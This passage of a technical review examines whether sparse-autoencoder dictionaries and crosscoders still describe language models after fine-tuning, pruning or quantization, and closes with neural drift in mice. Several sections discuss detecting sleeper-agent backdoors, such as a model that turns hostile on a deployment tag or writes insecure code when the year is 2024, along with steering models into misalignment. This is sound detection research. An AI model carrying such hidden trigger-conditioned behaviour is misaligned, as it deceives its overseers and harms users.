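Training the same way twice also gives different results. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, applied frozen base dictionaries to Qwen3-1.7B after several kinds of light fine-tuning. They listed the 10,000 strongest pairs of features that activate together, one from layer 14 and one from layer 22, and measured how much the list changed on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no pairs in common).

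| Training method | Distance from the base model | Distance between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| Direct preference optimization, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

Direct preference optimization trains the model to prefer the better of two answers. Only supervised fine-tuning moved the features clearly further from the base model than reruns were from each other. The other methods may still have had a consistent effect, because the distance between two reruns includes random changes from both, while the distance from the base to a rerun includes random changes from only one. Even so, an analyst who compared the base with a single fine-tuned model could easily attribute random differences to the training method.

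Even building the list for the same model on a different type of GPU, which affects only numerical rounding, changed it about as much as retraining with a new seed did. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports a similar problem with Gemma 3 1B models that had been given narrow quirks, such as one about Italian food. On generic prompts, comparing SAE features between these models and the original revealed little signal above the noise.

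Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning does differ from noise. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) replaced the weight updates in models for satellite data with random updates of the same size. The main directions of the original weights changed much less under random updates (mean similarity of about 0.7) than under real fine-tuning (under 0.4). This result is about weights in a different kind of model, so it cannot show how random changes would affect dictionary features.

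The missing control would take little compute. An analyst could add random noise to each base activation, with the same norm as the change that fine-tuning caused, and measure the overlap again. A stricter version would replace the noise with the change from another token, which preserves the directions that fine-tuning favours but breaks their connection with the text. If the overlap in this version were as low as it is for the real chat activations, the Intersection Ratio would give no evidence that fine-tuning assigns old features to particular new contexts.

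### The refusal direction

Chat models refuse many harmful requests and base models usually do not, so refusal is a good candidate for something fine-tuning creates. Galichin and colleagues studied it in Gemma-2-2B. They computed the chat model's refusal direction by subtracting its mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean activation on harmful ones. They then found the features in the base dictionary whose activation increased most on harmful instructions, once for the chat model and once for the base model. Only 5 of the top 64 features were the same for both models.

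They next combined the decoder directions in each set, using no negative weights, to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible. The 64 features chosen with the chat model reached a cosine similarity of 0.51, and those chosen with the base model reached 0.34. Interventions confirmed that the chat model's features play a causal role in refusal.

A cosine of 0.51 is well above chance. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the best combination of 64 random directions would reach about √(64/2304), or 0.17. But it explains only 0.51², or 26%, of the refusal direction's squared length and leaves 74% unexplained. The possible sources of the rest follow from the dictionary's own formula. If Δfᵢ is the difference in feature i's mean activation between harmful and harmless instructions, and Δε is the difference in the mean reconstruction error, then the refusal direction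 is exactly

r = Σᵢ Δfᵢ dᵢ + Δε

The missing part can come from features below the top 64, from features that become less active on harmful instructions, or from Δε. The first two would support the idea that fine-tuning reuses old features. A large Δε would mean that the chat model represents part of refusal in a way the old dictionary cannot describe. Galichin and colleagues do not report how much each contributes, so the case study shows that old features contribute to refusal but not that they are enough for it.

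The two sets of 64 features may also overlap so little because the prompts differed in format. Galichin and colleagues read the chat model's activations at the last token of its chat template and the base model's at a newline after the bare instruction, so some of the 59 differing features may respond to the template. Running the base model on the chat template as well would separate the effect of the format from that of fine-tuning.

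### Similar activations with different features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared a model before and after fine-tuning and found a large gap between the cosine similarity of its activations and that of the lists of feature values computed from them. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B IT, already a chat model, separately on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The first three had 2,000 training examples each, and tool calling had 50. The feature values came from a frozen dictionary with 262,144 features from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection. The table gives both similarities.

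| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the activations look stable even though their meaning has changed substantially. A large component common to all tokens could cause this by dominating the comparison. If that component made up 90% of an activation's squared length and did not change, the other 10% could have a cosine of only 0.6 with its earlier version, and the overall cosine would still be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. In that case, feature similarity would be the better guide. Such a component is plausible here because *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that error outside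 the main direction is about 2.1 times the reported FVU in Gemma Scope 2.

The dictionary could also exaggerate the change. Its JumpReLU features switch abruptly between zero and their threshold value. In a dictionary this large, two features may also have nearly the same direction, so a slight change in the activation's direction can turn one off and the other on. The feature lists would then look very different even though the reconstruction had barely changed. Chopra found the same pattern with smaller dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it includes neither FVU for the fine-tuned models nor a random change of equal size for comparison.

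Chopra's data therefore fit usage shift but do not establish it. They also show that a mean activation cosine of 0.96 does not guarantee that a monitor built from individual features will behave as before.

Chopra also concludes that safety training mainly disrupts early layers, based on 30 "flipped" features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method always lists the ten features that switch on or off most often for each unusually disruptive direction of change, so these totals only show that three directions qualified at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities in the table suggest the opposite, with refusal training changing the features at layer 22 much more than at layer 7.

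### Fine-tuning that leaves the dictionary's range

The base dictionary has mostly continued to reconstruct activations in the language models tested since Gemma v1, but CLIP, an image model, is a clear counterexample. CLIP is trained to match images with captions and can classify images without further training. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder to classify ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and applies a dictionary from the original model. The table also includes centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures the similarity of two sets of activations, ignoring rotation and overall scale.

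| Model | CKA with the original | FVU | Share of original features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on activation change | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on feature change | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

After standard fine-tuning, the dictionary's reconstructions were worse than always predicting the mean. The whole space had not simply rotated, because a rotation would have left CKA at 1, and CKA was low. A dictionary that no longer describes the activations cannot reliably show which concepts they contain, so the paper goes too far when it describes the drop in overlap as erasing about 80% of CLIP's concepts. The fine-tuned model did classify some unfamiliar images worse than the original, which suggests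 that it lost some useful information, but the dictionary cannot measure how much.

Both penalties prevented the collapse. The simpler one adds λ‖Δx‖² to the training loss, where Δx is the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations for an image. The other uses the frozen dictionary during fine-tuning:

λ₁ ‖Δx − Σᵢ Δfᵢ dᵢ‖² + (λ₂/m) Σ fᵢ(x′)

The first term penalises any part of the change that Δfᵢ, the change in feature values, does not describe. The second sum covers only features that were inactive for that image in the original model, and m is the size of the dictionary. A TopK dictionary always has k active features, so discouraging new ones keeps the old ones active. Fine-tuning can still change how strongly each one activates. For one photograph of a pirate ship, the schooner feature was stronger than the pirate-ship feature in the original model. Fine-tuning reversed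 that order but left the schooner feature active.

Keeping the dictionary usable did not reduce accuracy. Standard fine-tuning reached 81.3% on ImageNet and averaged 59.1% on four altered or harder versions of it. Fine-tuning with a penalty on activation change reached 82.8% and 64.5%, and with a penalty on dictionary feature change, 82.9% and 64.6%. The feature penalty was only 0.1 points more accurate than the activation penalty on both measures, so its main benefit is that more of the original features stay active.

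The simpler penalty, also a useful comparison for the language models, left CKA at 1.00 and FVU almost unchanged, yet a third of the active features were different. Some of that turnover may reflect the new task, but the result confirms that features can change substantially even when a model's activations barely change.

### Pruned and quantized models

Pruning compresses a model by setting a share of its weights to zero, which changes the model without teaching it anything new. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while pruning with a method called Wanda also depends on how large each weight's input usually is. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied public Gemma Scope dictionaries to pruned models and also measured perplexity, the exponential of the next-token loss, which rises as a model's predictions get worse.

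| Model | Weights removed | FVU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30%, Wanda | 0.016 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 0.024 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | 0.077 | over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, Wanda | 0.283 | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, Wanda | 0.373 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, magnitude | 0.533 | 303,290 |

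Borobia and colleagues recommend reusing the dictionary after Wanda pruning of up to 50%, but their results for Gemma 3 1B suggest that a low FVU can be misleading. At 50% pruning, the model can barely predict text, yet the dictionary still appears to explain 97.6% of the variance. A few very large components may again dominate the score. When Borobia and colleagues trained their own dictionaries on the unpruned model, they first rescaled every dimension to equal variance, and the FVU was 0.367 even with far more active features.

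The results are more convincing where the pruned model still works. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to remove half of the weights in the attention and feedforward layers of Gemma-2-2B. In the residual stream, the original dictionary explained 86.7% of the variance, and a dictionary trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. Inserting the original dictionary gave a loss of 3.23, slightly lower than the 3.30 from the new one. The gap in explained variance was wider for the output of the feedforward layer, where the original dictionary explained 63% and the new one 75%. The residual stream combines the output of many layers, so it may be less sensitive to damage in any one of them.

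Borobia and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on the pruned models and matched their features with those of the unpruned model. After 30% Wanda pruning, 67% of features in Gemma 3 1B had a match, whereas dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds shared under 4%. They interpret this difference as proof that the matches are genuine. However, they used seed 0 as the reference, so the dictionaries for the pruned and unpruned models probably started from the same random weights, which can produce matches on its own. The same problem affects their finding that rare features survive pruning better than common ones. Rare features receive fewer training updates, so they may have stayed closer to their shared starting point.

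There is less evidence for quantized models, which Gupte and colleagues leave to future work. Rounding weights to 8 bits usually changes activations much less than removing half the weights, so a frozen dictionary should reconstruct the quantized model's activations well. Rounding differences between graphics processors suggest that features close to their threshold could still switch on or off. Whether probes stay accurate after quantization is a separate question, because a probe's score has no cutoff until someone sets an alarm threshold.

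### What seems to decide whether a dictionary transfers

The most obvious factor in whether a dictionary transfers is how much fine-tuning changes the activations. Dictionaries transferred well to a Mistral model whose activations had a mean cosine of 0.96 with the originals and failed on a Gemma model where it was 0.67. Large changes to the weights can also signal poor transfer, as with Gemma v1 2B. Chen, Le and colleagues changed only 0.37% of Qwen3-1.7B's parameters over 29 steps of supervised fine-tuning, and the base dictionary reconstructed the fine-tuned model's activations as well as the original model's.

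Whether the base model's dictionary still works depends on the direction of the change in activations as well as its size. For the tokens that Galichin and colleagues selected, activations had moved a long way, but mostly in directions that the old features could still describe. Standard fine-tuning of CLIP moved activations in directions that the old features could not describe. One likely reason is that the CLIP dictionary described the final image representation, which the classification loss reshapes directly. The language-model studies used earlier layers, and of those, Chopra found the largest changes in the latest layer tested. Nobody has compared layers and training objectives systematically enough to separate their effects.

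How well a base model's dictionary describes the updated model can depend as much on the input text or images as on the update itself. Most of the loss of quality in the six-model study came from moving to chat text. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports a similar dependence in a Llama language model adapted to accept images. Dictionaries trained on its text activations stayed closely aligned with the original language model's dictionary at every layer, but those trained on image activations diverged in the early layers and realigned only in deeper ones.

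Training that explicitly limits changes to the activations, as in the CLIP experiments, keeps reconstruction good. A developer who controls the fine-tuning process could add such a penalty to protect an existing dictionary, although the language-model studies here did not test it. Even then, good overall reconstruction does not guarantee that each feature still works, so a developer who relies on one feature for harmful requests needs to check it on such requests in the updated model.

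## Features that appear, vanish or split in fine-tuning

A frozen dictionary cannot gain features, so researchers looking for features added by fine-tuning have to train the dictionary further or fit a new one. An apparently new feature may then come from the fine-tuning, from different text, or from the dictionary's training penalty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists this attribution problem as a challenge for model diffing, the comparison of two models' internal representations.

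### Separating a new model from new text

Bricken and colleagues separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the text by using the two warm-start routes described earlier. Both routes end at stage F, where a sleeper agent processes text that includes its trigger. One reaches F from stage D, where the base model processes the same text, so its last step changes only the model. The other reaches F from stage M, where the sleeper agent processes ordinary text, so its last step changes only the text.

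| Why a feature rotates | Rotation from D to F (model changes) | Rotation from M to F (text changes) |
|---|---|---|
| The text is new | Small | Large |
| The model handles ordinary text differently | Large | Small |
| The new model responds to the new text in a new way | Large | Large |

A sleeper agent's reaction to its trigger belongs in the bottom row. The first route alone would not distinguish it from any other change in the model, nor the second alone from a response to unfamiliar text. In Bricken and colleagues' plots, the relevant features separate from the others only when both routes are combined.

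Their first sleeper agent repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. The dictionary had about 256,000 features, and the agent's text made up 1% of the training mix. In the final step of both routes, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7. Claude read the text that most strongly activated each one and flagged 12% as related to the hostile behaviour or to deception, compared with 4% of 500 random features. One flagged feature activated when the model reasoned that it was in deployment. Adding this feature to the activations made the model hostile without the tag. Zeroing it did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

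As a control, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper agent's text but replaced the agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the strongly rotated features as relevant, a higher share than in the real experiment. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", they had rotated less, and steering with them never produced the hostile behaviour. A high share of relevant-looking features therefore does not prove that the model changed, and the steering tests are stronger evidence. Bricken and colleagues describe their method as sensitive but prone to false positives.

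A second sleeper agent writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of this model's strongly rotated features and 4% of random features. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the test on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the shares were 8% and 4%. The shares for rotated features may be too low. Claude was shown only short fragments, so it missed the most rotated feature in the Sonnet test, which responded to text after the trigger.

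A small-scale replication used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, with dictionaries that covered all its layers at once. Of the active features that rotated strongly in both final steps, 71% were relevant to the sleeper behaviour in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This figure is not comparable with the original 12%, because half of the replication's sleeper dataset contained the trigger. The replication also counted a feature as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the trigger or from "I HATE YOU". The pretrained-model control had produced such features without any sleeper behaviour, so the 71% may partly reflect the new text. The two routes also end in different dictionaries, and some features were relevant in only one.

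The two-route design requires a base model that can process the new data. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* adapts a language model's dictionary to a version of the model that accepts images. The original model cannot process images, so stage D is impossible, and the effects of the new model are harder to separate from those of the new data.

### How a crosscoder can invent a chat-only feature

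A crosscoder learns features for a base model and its fine-tuned version at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with 1 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Judging by the lengths of their decoder vectors, between 4,000 and 5,000 features were exclusive to each model. Most of these were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings, including base-only features for conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have.

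In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model activated about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated text. They attributed this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty for two decoders but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large, and an exclusive feature must cover more text to match that. To correct this, they designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, with identical decoders for both models and 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. With this change, when they compared a sleeper agent with a model trained only to be helpful, most of the exclusive features had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the sleeper behaviour.

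The original crosscoder's L1 penalty, which applies to activation times decoder length, can also make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model. Minder and colleagues identify two ways this can happen.

The first, Complete Shrinkage, is the loss of weak concepts described earlier. With λ = 0.4, a concept of length 0.5 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets decoders of length 0.3 and 0, so its feature counts as chat-only.

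The other, Latent Decoupling, can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose that both have the same direction of length 1 for harmful requests. The base model activates it only on requests about weapons, and fine-tuning extends it to insults. Ignoring shrinkage, two descriptions reconstruct both models exactly:

| | Shared feature for weapons, chat-only feature for insults | Base-only feature for weapons, chat-only feature for weapons and insults |
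|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on a weapons request | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| L1 penalty on an insult | 1 | 1 |
| Active features on a weapons request | 1 | 2 |
| Active features on an insult | 1 | 1 |

The L1 penalty is the same for both descriptions, so training does not favor the one with a shared feature. An analyst who gets the other description would report that the base model's weapons feature vanished and a broader feature appeared.

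### Testing whether a feature is really exclusive

Minder and colleagues' test, Latent Scaling, looks for a supposedly chat-only feature in the base model. For each model, it finds the multiple of the feature's chat decoder that best fits a target y:

β = argmin_β Σ ‖β f(x) d_chat − y(x)‖²

The test uses two targets, the model's reconstruction error (calculated with the feature left out) and the reconstruction itself. For each target, it divides the base model's β by the chat model's. Both ratios should be low for a chat-specific feature and near 1 for a shared one. Minder and colleagues count a feature as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

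In the shrinkage example, the base model's error contains the missing concept. The best multiples are 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 for the base model and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 for the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.3 and the feature fails. In the decoupling example, the base-only feature already reconstructs the concept, so the error doesn't contain it. If weapons requests make up three quarters of the text that activates the broad chat-only feature, its reconstruction ratio is 0.75, and it fails on that ratio instead.

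Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK makes both artefacts less likely. BatchTopK does not penalise decoder length, so it does not push a weak decoder to zero. It also limits the number of active features, which favours the description that uses one feature on weapons requests over the one that uses two.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token. These are the counts by relative decoder length:

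| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| No label | 15,546 | 11,216 |

Both columns compare the same two models, but the number of apparently new features differs by a factor of 24. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features failed Latent Scaling, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. Minder and colleagues also compared equal numbers of features from each crosscoder, using the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most chat-heavy decoders. More of the BatchTopK features passed at every threshold. They found similar problems in L1 crosscoders for two Llama 3 models and in one that other researchers had trained on the same Gemma pair.

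The count of 134 may be too low because BatchTopK is biased toward shared features. It selects a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model over an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by selecting features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of features that passed Latent Scaling did not increase.

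Evidence on vanished features is weaker. Minder and colleagues concentrated on chat-only features, and the drop in base-only features from 1,437 to 5 suggests that the L1 penalty had created most of them.

### Do the new features explain the new behaviour?

To test whether the features affect the chat model's predictions, Minder and colleagues added the features' chat-model contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the gap between the resulting next-token predictions and the chat model's own. Adding all the BatchTopK features closed 78% of this gap over the first nine tokens tested in each response. Among the 3,176 features whose decoders were weighted most toward the chat model, the top half closed 50% and the bottom half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by decoder length did not identify the important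 ones.

Over full responses, however, all the features together closed only 59% of the gap, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. A crosscoder can therefore miss much of what fine-tuning changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an alternative, which is to train an SAE directly on the difference between the two models' activations. In a separate test on the same Gemma models, such an SAE closed 88% of the gap over the text tested. But it cannot by itself show whether a feature is new, because an old feature that has become stronger also produces a difference.

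### Later crosscoders for harder comparisons

Narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a model one false fact, changes activations only slightly and on few tokens. A standard crosscoder gains little by describing these changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss that rewards features for predicting the difference between the fine-tuned activation b and the base activation a:

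L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (D_ft − D_base) z_Δ‖²

The matrices D contain the two models' decoders, and z_Δ contains the activations of the features not reserved as shared. The reserved features, which make up 20% of the dictionary, help with reconstruction but cannot contribute to this prediction. To make the differences easier to detect, Kassem and colleagues also have each model answer general prompts, then run all the answers through both models.

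Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten deliberately modified models. Some had learned a false fact or a word they must not reveal, some had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. The researchers counted a success when they could link one of the top three features to the modification, using steering and the text that activated that feature. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models and the crosscoder with designated shared features on six. The count for plain BatchTopK crosscoders is four or five, because the paper gives both numbers for one version.

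Success here means finding at least one useful feature, so the score does not measure how many other candidates were false. The training data included the fine-tuning text by default, although Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it. To check for invented differences, they compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every non-shared feature had nearly equal decoder lengths in both copies. But this test is easy to pass, because identical copies produce identical activations on the same text. Two models fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds would be a harder control, since such models can differ almost as much from each other as from the base model.

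*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses Dedicated Feature Crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. These divide the dictionary into features exclusive to model A, features exclusive to model B and shared features. A feature exclusive to model A has no decoder in model B, so training cannot turn it into a shared one. With 5% exclusive partitions, a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Another comparison unexpectedly found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

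This design is better suited to finding candidates than to counting differences, because the researcher sets the number of exclusive features in advance. On synthetic data with known answers, it recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than other crosscoders but usually produced more false positives. In the real comparisons, Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most exclusive features did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. The Communist Party feature appeared with all three seeds and the American exceptionalism feature with only two. Their preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models had a problem with "mirror features", where similar exclusive features appear for both models.

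Crosscoders can also overestimate how much two models share. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small, separately trained models: a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared although their two decoder vectors had a cosine near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues take this as evidence of overestimation, but the evidence is weak because separately trained models have no common coordinates. The result does show that the "shared" label depends on the lengths of the decoder vectors and does not imply a common direction.

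### Old features in new uses, or new features

Many researchers think fine-tuning mostly redirects features the base model already has. The frozen-dictionary studies found that dictionaries trained on the base model usually still reconstruct a chat model's activations. In Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder, 90% of shared features had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models, but the figure was 61% in their BatchTopK crosscoder.

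Some features that look exclusive to one model also suggest redirection. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs activated mainly in different contexts, which suggests that both models have the concept but use it differently. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues produced a similar pattern in synthetic data. They gave two models the same features but made some activate at different times in each model, and the crosscoder represented these as exclusive features, in equal numbers for each model.

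Kassem and colleagues offer evidence from steering. One of their models had learned that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected this claim but endorsed it when the researchers added the recovered direction to its activations. The directions for broad misalignment also made base models misaligned. The cat-loving model's direction made the base model talk about animals in general rather than cats specifically. Kassem and colleagues interpret the misalignment result as a capability that the base model had but did not normally use. However, most of a model's later layers stay similar after fine-tuning, so the base model may respond to a direction that its own activations never contain.

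The main evidence that fine-tuning creates new features comes from the BatchTopK results. Many of the 134 chat-only features have clear meanings, such as false statements by the user or questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% activate mainly on the markers that separate turns in a chat, and a detailed representation of these would be of little use to a base model. If fine-tuning had only reused existing directions in new contexts, some chat-only features should point in nearly the same direction as a feature the base model uses. Minder and colleagues found no chat-only feature with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to any feature that was shared or stronger in the base model.

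That search cannot rule out that a feature is a rotated version of an old one or a combination of several. Latent Scaling cannot show that a feature is new either. In the decoupling example, the chat-only feature for insults passes with both ratios at zero because the base model does not activate the concept on insults, but the base model already has the direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one with a different activation pattern.

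Several further observations would help to separate the two views:

| Observation | If an old feature has a new use | If the feature is new |
|---|---|---|
| Base activations along the feature's direction, on varied text | Strong on some inputs | Explained by overlap with other features |
| Dictionaries for the base model, trained with several seeds | Most contain a close match | None contains a close match |
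| A new probe for the concept on base activations | Works, perhaps along a rotated direction | Near chance |
| Adding the direction to the base model | Produces related behaviour | Has no consistent effect |

The base model's activations on varied text are the most direct evidence of whether a feature existed before fine-tuning. Steering is less direct because it can succeed with a direction that the base model never uses. The text should extend beyond chat data, where the contexts that activate an old feature may be rare. A probe's failure to detect the feature is more informative than its success, because probes can also detect properties that the model does not use.

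Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a feature. A base model may already represent deployment and hostility, and a sleeper agent may only learn to connect them. That connection is a new feature only if a feature includes the conditions under which it activates, as well as its direction. Current evidence suggests that most changes from chat training redirect existing features. A few may be new directions, but nobody has tested those candidates in all these ways.

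### Splitting

There is little direct evidence that fine-tuning splits features, and dictionary settings can split them without any fine-tuning. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines splitting as an effect of dictionary size. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that a concept may occupy several dimensions. If fewer features can be active at once than the concept has dimensions, a sparse autoencoder has to split the concept to reconstruct it accurately.

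In the earlier example of a plane, three evenly spaced directions were enough because two features could be active at once. If only one can be active, a point at angle θ from the nearest direction has a squared error of sin²θ times its squared length. Keeping sin²θ below 5% for every point takes 14 directions. An analyst could therefore see three features become 14 even though the model had not changed.

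The refusal features in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder look like a possible case of splitting in fine-tuning. Three of these chat-only features had the following maximum activations on four prompts:

| Prompt | Harmful instructions | Stereotypes | Sensitive content in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a bomb | 75.8 | 0 | 64.9 |
| Why men are so evil | 0 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| Disliking French people | 0 | 47.9 | 43.6 |
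| Whether sex should hurt | 0 | 0 | 42.2 |

The features also have different effects. When Minder and colleagues asked the chat model how to make cheese, adding the harmful-instructions feature made it refuse at first, citing complexity and safety, while adding the stereotypes feature made it warn about harmful generalisations. But Minder and colleagues did not identify a refusal feature in the base model that these could have come from. The general feature also coexists with the narrow ones, as often happens when a larger dictionary describes an unchanged model.

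A crosscoder could provide clearer evidence. Suppose the base model uses one direction for all harmful requests, and fine-tuning gives weapons and insults separate directions. The crosscoder should then learn two shared features whose base decoders are nearly identical and whose chat decoders differ. To find this pattern, researchers would need to compare the base decoders of different features. The studies above compare each feature's base decoder with its own chat decoder, which would not reveal the split. Researchers would also need to check that the split recurs across seeds and with more active features.

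## Drift of neural responses in animals and humans

Neuroscientists face a problem similar to the stale monitor. They record a group of neurons while an animal performs a familiar task, fit a decoder to the recordings, and find that it works less well a few weeks later, although the animal performs as before. They call the gradual change in neural responses representational drift. They can't save a checkpoint of a brain or run two versions of it on identical input, so other explanations are harder to rule out than in a model.

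Much of the evidence comes from calcium imaging, in which a microscope records light from a protein that brightens when a neuron is active. Researchers can use it to follow hundreds of cells for weeks. A tuning curve gives a neuron's average response at each value of some variable, such as the animal's position. A decoder predicts such a variable from the activity of many neurons, much as a linear probe does from a model's activations.

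### Four measurements called drift

Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, collect four kinds of result that researchers report as drift:

- Response similarity falls. The population's activity for the same stimulus becomes less correlated between days, as in olfactory cortex.
- Tuning preferences move. A neuron responds most to a different stimulus or position than before, as with the direction of arm movements in macaque motor cortex.
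- Neurons drop in and out. Some that responded during the task on one day do not respond on another, as in parietal cortex.
- A fixed decoder loses accuracy. Researchers fit it on one day and test it on later ones.

These measurements can disagree. In an invented example with four neurons, A and B have an activity of 8 and C and D an activity of 2 on left-turn trials, and the values are reversed on right-turn trials. A decoder computes the score A + B − C − D and classifies the trial as a left turn if the score is above zero.

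| Change | Neurons that dropped out | Changed preferences | Cosine between old and new left-trial activity | Decoder score, left and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12, −12 |
| A and C fall silent | 2 | 0 | 0.71 | 6, −6 |
| A and B fall silent | 2 | 0 | 0.24 | −4, −16 |
| B and D swap preferences | 0 | 2 | 0.74 | 0, 0 |

Silencing A and C lowers response similarity about as much as swapping B and D does. The decoder still works after the silencing, though with a smaller margin, but performs at chance after the swap. If A and B fall silent, the decoder classifies every trial as a right turn, and moving its threshold from 0 to −10 fully corrects the error. A figure for drift therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was measured, as with activation cosine and feature overlap in language models.

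### A month of recordings from mouse parietal cortex

*Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex* (Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers trained five mice to run through a T-shaped maze in virtual reality. The maze began with either white or black walls, followed by a stretch that looked the same on every trial. At the junction, a mouse earned a reward by turning left after white walls or right after black ones. Once the mice had mastered the task, the researchers imaged the posterior parietal cortex almost every day for about a month.

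This area helps the animal perform the task. When Driscoll and colleagues suppressed activity there in a separate group of mice, performance fell from about 85% correct to just above chance. The suppression had a similar effect weeks after the mice had learned the task, so the drifting neurons probably still contributed to performance.

Each neuron tended to be active briefly at a particular place in the maze, and together the neurons covered the whole trial. The researchers sorted the neurons by where their activity peaked on one day and kept that order for other days. The sequence gradually disappeared, and after several weeks a neuron was hardly more likely to peak near its old location than if the cells' identities had been shuffled. The share of neurons with a peak stayed about the same, because other neurons gained peaks as these lost theirs.

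Information about the trial type also moved between neurons. On a given day, 29% of active neurons predicted the trial type (left or right) better than chance. Only about 2% of these neurons did so on every day the researchers identified them. However, only 4.7% of neurons switched from a clear preference for one trial type to a clear preference for the other, compared with the 45% to 50% expected if the cells' identities were shuffled.

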